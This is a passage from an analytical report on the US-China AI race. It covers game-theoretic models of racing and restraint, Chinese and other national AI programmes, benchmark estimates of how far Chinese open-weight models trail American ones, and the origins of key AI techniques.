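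RAND notes that limited compute forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for future sanctions. If frontier models improved slowly for several years, these companies could invest more in domestic chips and software without falling further behind.

Parrack replies that even if China caught up, American companies could speed up again. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and that this might let it do research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The United States could then rebuild a lead it had used up on safety. But this works only while the compute advantage lasts, so it offers the least protection in a slowdown long enough for China to build its own chips.

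## The view that racing is a political choice, and what other countries want

Some writers think that how fast China's leaders and companies choose to develop AI matters more than how fast they could develop it without American help, and that this choice depends partly on how Americans behave. On this view, a race begins when two governments believe they are in one, and each government can lead the other to believe it.

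Two law professors make this case in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026). They argue that when one country spends more on AI to protect itself, its rival sees a threat and spends more too, and both end up less safe, which international relations scholars call a security dilemma. They also argue that the race has no finish line. The space race had the Moon landing, but a country that leads in AI has to keep leading, and could win for good only by permanently disabling its rival.

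They consider one exception, self-improving AI, because it might let a small lead grow quickly, but they doubt the lead would grow fast enough to last. They wrote this in May. In November, METR found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress, which makes their doubt harder to defend.

### The race as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. The table gives one country's score for each combination in two games. Higher is better, and the rival faces the same scores.

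| This country | Its rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 10 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to set out the view it opposes. In its version, a country that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking them. People who say that China won't pause whatever America does usually have something like this game in mind.

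The other game, the stag hunt, is named after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them could catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is a stag hunt. If the rival holds back, a country scores 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. If the rival races, racing is slightly better than being the only one to hold back. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does, and both would prefer that neither races.

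The amount of trust needed depends on the scores. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it can expect a score of 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an agreement could hold even if inspections were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low only because they score mutual restraint at 10, to reflect how dangerous they think a race would be. If they scored it at 3, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

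The table also shows each country choosing only once. Real governments can reconsider every month and speed up if a rival does. Repeated choices make cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats gains only until the other side notices. Noticing could take a while, since AI research is hard to observe from outside.

### Beliefs that turn one game into the other

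The important difference between the games is whether a country would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. That depends on how much it expects to gain by coming first and how likely it thinks racing is to end in disaster.

Suppose racing alone scores 4 if it goes well, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but carries a probability q of losing control of the AI, which scores −10. The expected score is 4(1 − q) − 10q, or 4 − 14q. This falls below the 3 from mutual restraint when q is above one fourteenth, or about 7 per cent. A leader would therefore still want to race alone at an estimated risk of 2 per cent, but not at 15 per cent. If a second racer would add a lot to the danger, a leader who was worried enough would hold back even while the rival raced.

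Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how much a country gains by winning the race. A rival could steal the winning model or sabotage the data centre that runs it, and very fast development makes it more likely that nobody controls the result. They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the score when both race from 2 to 1, and say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But their revised scores don't quite support holding back. A country that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. The score for racing alone would have to fall a little further for the game to become a stag hunt. They warn readers not to rely on the exact numbers, so this is a flaw in their illustration more than a refutation of their argument.

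Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, set out the KU Leuven model in which a leader may pause while a laggard races. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both countries race if the catastrophe is mild and pause if it is bad enough. In between, the countries play a stag hunt in one range, and only the laggard races in another. Pausing is attractive in more cases when the winner's prize is smaller, or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

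In the model by Roussel and colleagues, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. Whether the United States and China are nearly level depends on the measure, since their best AI systems are only months apart but the United States has far more computing power. The model combines such measures into a single number. The researchers accept that there is little room for a moratorium at present, but they consider only a complete pause. A mild slowdown should require less trust, because a country that slows slightly loses less if its rival cheats.

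A government that considers superintelligence dangerous may still build it if it is more afraid of a rival doing so. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, while holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore decides to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

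If Washington put the chance of China building it at 5 per cent, the same reasoning would favour stopping. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that American racing makes Chinese racing more likely, by persuading Beijing that China must race to avoid domination. American officials could then be reacting to a danger they had helped create. The two philosophers do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is.

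### What China's government and companies want

Kyle Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution think tank, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services. He said they are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

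Official plans support him. The "AI Plus" initiative, which China's cabinet launched in August 2025, sets targets for AI adoption, including a 90 per cent penetration rate for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. According to Chan, robots and other "embodied AI" are a major priority of the newest Five-Year Plan and a key target of a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?*, he described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Ó hÉigeartaigh's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

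Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Chan says that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and the founders of Moonshot and Zhipu have described their companies' goals in much the same way. Talk of AGI attracts researchers and investors, so it is weak evidence of how much a company would give up to pursue it. But these companies would have reason to keep improving their models anyway, since better models win customers.

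The companies' aims would therefore be enough to keep Chinese AI development going if the United States slowed down. The government's aims matter more for whether China would make a special effort to overtake the United States or agree to slow down too. If Chan is right, a special effort is less likely, because a government that doesn't expect a decisive advantage from winning has little reason to fund one. But that wouldn't make China more likely to slow down, because leaders who regard AI as a useful industrial technology, like the internet, may see little danger in it and so little reason to stop.

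R. David Edelman, a former adviser to President Obama, qualified this picture on the same podcast. He thought the idea of a race was more deeply rooted in Chinese politics and economics than in American policy, where people mostly use it to justify decisions they have already made. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how large technology companies have promoted the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The rivalry may still be real, but these are reasons not to infer Beijing's intentions from American speeches.

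Chips are the clearest case of China reacting to American policy. Chinese governments had supported a domestic chip industry for decades, but Chan says that two waves of American export controls, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, made self-sufficiency a priority. The newest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls. This supports the claim that China's choices depend on America's, but China was reacting to being held back, and there has been no American slowdown in AI for it to react to. China's reaction also suggests a difficulty for Amodei, who wants to tighten the controls and eventually coordinate with the Chinese government.

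### Beijing's reply and the talks with Washington

Beijing has neither accepted nor clearly rejected a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, speaking for the Foreign Ministry on 14 September, did not say what China would do if American companies slowed down. Chinese experts in the Global Times were more hostile. Li Yong said that talk of runaway AI was a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi accused Americans of assuming that others would treat them as Americans would treat others, but he also said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone.

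The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump's meetings with China's president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May and Washington in September led to agreements to improve communication about AI risks.

In September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the US and Chinese governments to contact each other about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial intelligence" makes the technology sound fake. The White House said the next exchange would take place by November.

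In a speech that month, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government put this in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

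None of the announced measures limits how fast either country develops AI. An incident channel could keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and regular meetings between officials might build some trust. But neither government could use the channel to check whether the other had slowed down.

After the September summit, Trump said that the "United States of America is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to open up American AI to China. In a stag hunt, a government that hears its rival say it will not slow down should race. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

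### Programmes outside the United States and China

Few other countries are trying to build the most capable models. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman says that Europe has an "OK" frontier model but is "not in the running", and that no country outside Europe, the United States and China has one. Many governments still pay for national AI programmes. One reason is the fear that an American supplier could one day cut them off, which Edelman says he heard repeatedly at the Munich Security Conference. Having some control over the AI they use is a more modest aim than overtaking the companies that make it.

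**Britain** mainly funds safety testing, adoption and computing for researchers. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, and the government later set aside up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American parent company funds it and would presumably have to apply an American slowdown there too.

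**France** has Europe's most serious contender, Mistral, a private company that trains its own base models, largely on Nvidia chips. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, most of it private money for data centres. The **European Union** announced about €1 billion in October 2025 to help European industries use AI, and it has proposed €20 billion for several "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The gigafactories could train large models if companies with the necessary skills used them, but Europe does not make chips that could replace Nvidia's.

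The **Gulf states** are investing mostly in data centres. The United Arab Emirates is building a very large site in Abu Dhabi with American partners, including OpenAI. Saudi Arabia set up a state-backed company, Humain, in 2025 to build data centres and Arabic models. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and the Emirati company G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Both countries have trained their own models, but an Abu Dhabi university and G42 built their K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen. The Gulf states can afford to try to build a frontier model, but the US government can still block chip sales to them.

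**South Korea** comes closest to a state programme for frontier models. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build domestic models with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading ones, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in regular rounds. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's model contained components from Qwen. South Korean companies make much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips, but the government and large companies planned to buy more than 260,000 processors from Nvidia. Because the 95 per cent target is measured against the leading models made elsewhere, the programme aims to follow the frontier closely.

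**Japan** has some frontier ambition, but much of its present work starts from other developers' models. Its 2025 AI law is mainly meant to encourage research and use, while a separate programme helps domestic developers pay for computing. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about ¥1 trillion (more than $6 billion) over five years on a large domestic model, with robots as an important use. Chan notes that Japanese teams are also building on models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

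**India** spends mostly on access and applications. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, rents out computing at subsidised prices, mainly on foreign chips. It has also supported domestic base models, including one with 105 billion parameters that Sarvam AI presented in February 2026. These models are meant to work well in Indian languages at low cost, not to match the best American ones.

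**Canada** has strong researchers and one well-known developer, Cohere, which trains its own base models, mainly for business customers. The government announced a C$2 billion computing strategy in 2024 and offered Cohere up to C$240 million towards a data centre. This money helps a Canadian company survive against much larger competitors, but it would not pay for a frontier programme. Cohere also depends on American chips.

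### How many are trying to reach the frontier

At least five Chinese companies are seriously trying to reach the frontier: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance. ByteDance's founder has said he wants to get ahead, not just narrow the gap. Outside China, Mistral has the clearest ambition to reach the frontier but much less money and computing power, and the South Korean teams are aiming just below it. Other countries mostly want to use AI, host it, or have a model that suits their own language and laws.

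For now, it is reasonable to treat the race as one between the United States and China. An agreement between them would cover nearly every developer with a realistic chance of reaching the frontier in the next year or two. A longer slowdown could change that. Chinese open-weight models give any country with enough chips a good starting point, and if both leaders stopped advancing for several years, South Korea, France or a Gulf state might decide it could reach the frontier.

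## How far other countries are behind

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to seven months behind the best American ones, although some tests give gaps as short as six weeks or as long as ten months. Estimates vary partly because researchers test different things and convert test scores into months in different ways.

### Turning scores into months

Researchers start with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Suppose a Chinese model released in June scores 60 per cent, and an American model first scored 60 per cent in January. The Chinese model is five months behind. This is the backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. If the best American model scores 75 per cent in June, the forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach 75 per cent. That gap has to be forecast, so people who quote a gap in months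 usually mean the backward-looking one.

The backward-looking gap changes abruptly because companies release new models only every few weeks or months. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, found that Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the gap had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026, only because a month had passed without a better open-weight model.

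A single benchmark covers few skills and stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so researchers combine many. The simplest way is a weighted average, such as the Intelligence Index, for which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis chooses the tests and their weights. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the index's weight in July. The analyst considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability.

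Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, avoids choosing weights by hand. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical method developed for school and university exams. Each model has one unknown number, its capability, C. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty, D, which is the capability a model needs to score 50 per cent, and its slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is:

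1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 155 should score about 73 per cent, and one with a capability of 145 about 27 per cent. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Models don't all need to take the same tests, and a good score on a hard test counts for more than the same score on an easy one. The scale is arbitrary; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

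The main weakness of the ECI is that it rates models' abilities on a single scale. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a middling score, which describes neither ability well.

### The main estimates

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while nearly all the leading American ones are closed, meaning customers can use them only through a service the developer controls. The gap between open-weight and closed models, which several of the estimates below measure, is therefore a reasonable guide to the gap between the two countries.

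Two of the estimates concern hacking ability. One is from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and the other is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based its estimate on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch's.

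| Source | Date | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 3 months on average since 2023 |
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Chinese and American models, ECI | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, ECI | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
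| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, Artificial Analysis tests | 3 months |

Epoch's average lag for Chinese models is more than twice its October 2025 average for open-weight models. One reason is that some open-weight models are American. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model for a few weeks in 2024, which shortened the open-weight average but not the Chinese one. Epoch also used a more generous rule for open-weight models, counting one as having caught up if the difference in scores could be due to chance. In the May 2026 analysis, Epoch found that the open-weight average would rise from four months to six if the open-weight model had to score strictly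 higher.

The seven-month average also includes the early period when China was furthest behind. No Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out. Applying Epoch's rule for Chinese models to its May 2026 scores gives a more recent gap of five months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first American model to beat that score by more than a point was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025.

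AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as an American model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and it can't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or struggled because the task was long. The second explanation would matter more for the pace of AI development, since automated research also involves long tasks.

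The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when Zhipu released it, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In May, Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous of these abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch's October estimate is at the low end of that range.

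### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Some results suggested that China had caught up. K3 came first in a ranking of models at building web pages, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

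On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Fable 5, which was 37 days older. It was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind. scaling01 estimated where it fell between the two and put the gap at 1.5 months.

The ECI gave a much longer gap. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, just above GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. This put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, and probably close to 5.3. The score's 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's May scores, the bottom of that interval is about level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and the top with GPT-5.5, from April 2026. That uncertainty alone means the gap could have been anywhere from three to seven months.

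The analyst scaling01 projected when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to selected partners on 7 April. The analyst put its ECI at about 161, 5.5 points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year, so at that rate the company needed about five more months. It would reach 161 in late December, 8.6 months after the launch of Mythos Preview, and Zhipu would reach it about a week later. On the trend for the best Chinese models overall, the match would come 11 months after the launch, with a 90 per cent range of about nine to 14 months.

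The forward-looking gap was longer because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models American companies were selling in the spring, and because Chinese models were improving more slowly on this scale. If the United States halted, the forward-looking gap would be more relevant, since it measures how long a follower needs to reach a fixed point. But extending the trend lines assumes that Chinese companies would keep improving at the same rate without new American models to learn from.

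### Whether a Chinese model has reached Mythos Preview

On general tasks, the Chinese company Moonshot probably reached roughly the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview by early November, seven months after Mythos Preview launched and some weeks ahead of Moonshot's own trend line. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro must have beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 in Raschka's comparison, because the later Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to match its score. Fable 5 has an ECI of 160 and is probably a smaller model that Anthropic trained from Mythos Preview, according to scaling01.

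The conclusion is uncertain because Raschka's scores come from Artificial Analysis, whose tests have tended to overrate Chinese models. When scaling01 used Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index to predict its ECI, the prediction was almost three points too high. Correcting for an error of that size could put Kimi K3.1 Pro back below Mythos Preview.

The evidence is weaker for hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview famous. In October Epoch found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before publication was mid-March to mid-April, and Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in the middle of that period. AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

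### Why the estimates differ

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. In late October Artificial Analysis replaced many of its tests, so that private questions or hidden answers made up 60 per cent of the weight for the first time. The lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one grew from three points to 12, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37 per cent on a set of very hard academic questions, compared with 68 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, but it beat every other model on a test of command-line work. Someone who cares mainly about one ability could reasonably conclude that China is ahead or far behind, depending on the ability.

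Developers can also train towards benchmarks. If the questions are public, they may end up in the training data, or a developer may train a model on very similar ones. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models*, looked for this effect in 17 benchmarks. For each one, they recorded when a closed model first passed scores of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and so on, and how much later an open-weight model did. The gap was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, and counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference.

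Some of that difference may come from the testing. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. OpenAI also had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that the study counts as private. Even so, Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap on real work is even larger, because closed developers get more feedback from business customers and focus less on benchmarks.

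Unreleased American models make the measured gap too small. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, and Epoch can't score a model until enough public results exist. According to scaling01, China appeared to catch up in July partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models while the release rules were unclear. American companies also test their models more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 thinks could hide another month of their lead. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, which would make the true gap smaller. But a rule that delayed American releases without slowing development would make China seem to catch up even if the true gap hadn't narrowed.

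Two models with the same score may also differ in size and cost. Kimi K3 has almost twice as many parameters as scaling01 estimates for Opus 4.8, which makes matching Opus on some tests less impressive. Mozilla suggests using at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware reports that the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so the gap for an organisation with one server is larger than the four-month figure.

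The Chinese models are cheaper. AISI found that a long hacking test cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did worse. A country with slightly weaker but much cheaper models can run more copies if it has enough chips.

### Whether the gap is closing

The gap is much smaller than it was in 2023, but it has not shrunk steadily. Ihle and colleagues found that it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, and that it had grown since. Mozilla found a similar pattern, with the gap falling from eight percentage points in January 2024 to almost zero in February 2025, then rising to 3.3, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*.

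On the older versions of the Artificial Analysis index, the gap kept narrowing in 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it at almost 10 months in December 2024 and 2 to 3.5 months by June 2026. After Kimi K3, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5 months, from 6 to 9 before (Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*). AISI's tests also showed progress by open-weight models, which had been 6 to 10 months behind at hacking through most of 2025.

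Since then the United States seems to have pulled ahead again. By late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 points to 47 on the new Artificial Analysis index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 18-point lead was up from 12 a month earlier. The article estimates that the gap could grow to nine months as Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and find American models harder to distil.

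Predictions of when the gap will close have a poor record. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the recent trend and forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about a year. However, scaling01 found that the Chinese and American trend lines on the ECI never meet.

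The difference in capability can also grow while the gap in months stays the same. If the leader doubles its speed, as METR thinks Anthropic nearly has, and the follower speeds up enough to stay five months behind, those five months contain about twice as much progress as before. Estimates in months are therefore a poor measure of how much more an American model can do.

### Europe and other countries

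Every model that has topped the ECI since 2023 came from an American company, although Epoch AI also credits some of Google DeepMind's work to Britain. In May 2025, France was behind both the United States and China. Mistral Medium 3, a French model from that month, scored 134.2 in the October 2025 version of the ECI. OpenAI's o1-preview had passed that level almost eight months before Mistral's model, and a DeepSeek model had reached 136.2 in March 2025.

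There is little sign that Mistral has since overtaken the Chinese developers. When Artificial Analysis introduced its new index in late October 2026, the highest score for a model with published weights was 32, while the best closed model scored 58. IT之家 reports that the two models that scored 32 were both Chinese.

The best recent open-weight model from outside China is Ergo, from the American company Amazon. It was 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon released it in December, according to HeadTopics, compared with about 90 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro at the time. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, developers elsewhere who wanted to build on the best open-weight model would have to start from one almost three months further behind the frontier.

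## Where AI techniques come from and how they spread

Chinese developers both invent their own methods and quickly pick up American ones, and either could keep them only a few months behind the United States. Most of the ideas that changed what models can do came from American companies, while Chinese researchers have been most original in making such ideas cheaper to use.

### Where the main techniques began

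The table lists 11 techniques behind current models. Most appear in the catalogues in *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) and *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

| Technique | Year | Origin | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | Google, US | Relates each part of a text directly to the other parts, and processes them all at once during training |
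| Mixture-of-experts (modern form) | 2017 | Google, US | Splits a model into many parts and uses only a few for each fragment of text, so a larger model needs little extra computing |
| Training on human feedback | 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind, US and Britain | Adjusts a model towards the answers that people prefer |
| Scaling laws | 2020 | OpenAI, US | Predict how much a model will improve with more compute, data and parameters |
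| Rotary position embedding | 2021 | Zhuiyi Technology, China | Encodes the distance between words by rotating the numbers that represent them |
| Chain-of-thought | 2022 | Google, US | Gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers |
| Compute-optimal ("Chinchilla") scaling | 2022 | DeepMind, Britain and US | Divides a compute budget efficiently between a larger model and more training data |
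| FlashAttention | 2022 | Stanford University, US | Speeds up the transformer's calculations by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | 2024 | DeepSeek, China | Trains a model by comparing several of its answers to the same question |
| Multi-head latent attention (MLA) | 2024 | DeepSeek, China | Compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so long documents need less memory |
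| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | 2024 | OpenAI, US | Rewards correct final answers, so that a model learns to work through a problem at length first |

Six of the 11 came from the United States alone, two from Americans and Britons together, and three from China. OpenAI, Google or Google's subsidiary DeepMind contributed to seven, so the work is concentrated in a few companies as much as in one country.

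Other lists give somewhat different results. Cottier and colleagues traced 26 techniques that came from companies, and credited 14 to Google, five to OpenAI and three to Meta. They left out work done only at universities and warn that their choice of techniques was somewhat arbitrary. Barnett catalogued 36 techniques used to pretrain two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The United States alone produced 22 of these and China six. Of the 17 techniques in DeepSeek-V3, 11 came from outside China. Only one of the 24 in Llama 3, rotary position embedding, came from China.

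Barnett thinks these figures overstate China's share, because developers tend to cite their own work and DeepSeek built one of the two models. Catalogues of published techniques also miss any that American companies have kept secret. But both catalogues end before 2025, so they leave out the period when Chinese developers have been strongest.

Credit for older ideas is spread more widely. In 2015, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network and are used in every transformer. Researchers in Montreal developed an earlier form of the attention mechanism central to the transformer. The origin of a single idea can also be disputed. In 2017, a Californian laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu published regularities much like OpenAI's scaling laws, but OpenAI was the company that risked a large training budget on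 them.

### How a technique reaches a competitor

The simplest way for an AI technique to spread is through a published paper. Google described the transformer in full in 2017, and anyone with enough chips could build one. Open weights and code reveal more, because a developer can inspect a working model, measure it and train it further. These releases don't usually include the training data or records of failed experiments.

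An idea can spread through a product even when nobody explains how the product works. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier ranked publicity about the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3 as the most important factor in speeding up its imitators. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they had been slow to see how useful such a model would be and how predictably it would improve with size.

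ChatGPT may have had a similar effect in China. AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, quotes an unnamed source who thinks that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT in 2022. The company had also been considering nuclear fusion and air taxis.

Finally, researchers can reconstruct a method from what its inventors have revealed, sometimes with help from gossip or colleagues who have changed jobs. A few cases show roughly how long this takes.

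### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 with a paper that explained how it worked. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but kept it private. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate attempt to copy GPT-3, followed 23 months after it. In August 2022, 27 months after GPT-3, Tsinghua University and the Chinese developer Zhipu announced GLM-130B, which Cottier judged probably better than GPT-3.

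Cottier concluded that compute had been the main obstacle, followed by expertise. Ideas and data had caused little delay, because most of the ideas were public. Compute, including trial runs, cost an estimated $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Better chips explain part of the drop, and Meta could also use software that other companies had since released for training large models.

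Cottier also estimated that, if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have taken about six months to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the scaling laws behind them, with a 90 per cent range of one to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, but it suggests that even a major advance may not depend on one company for long. It is weaker evidence that such an advance does not depend on one country, because the people most likely to make the discovery next worked for Google and DeepMind, which an American slowdown would presumably restrain as well.

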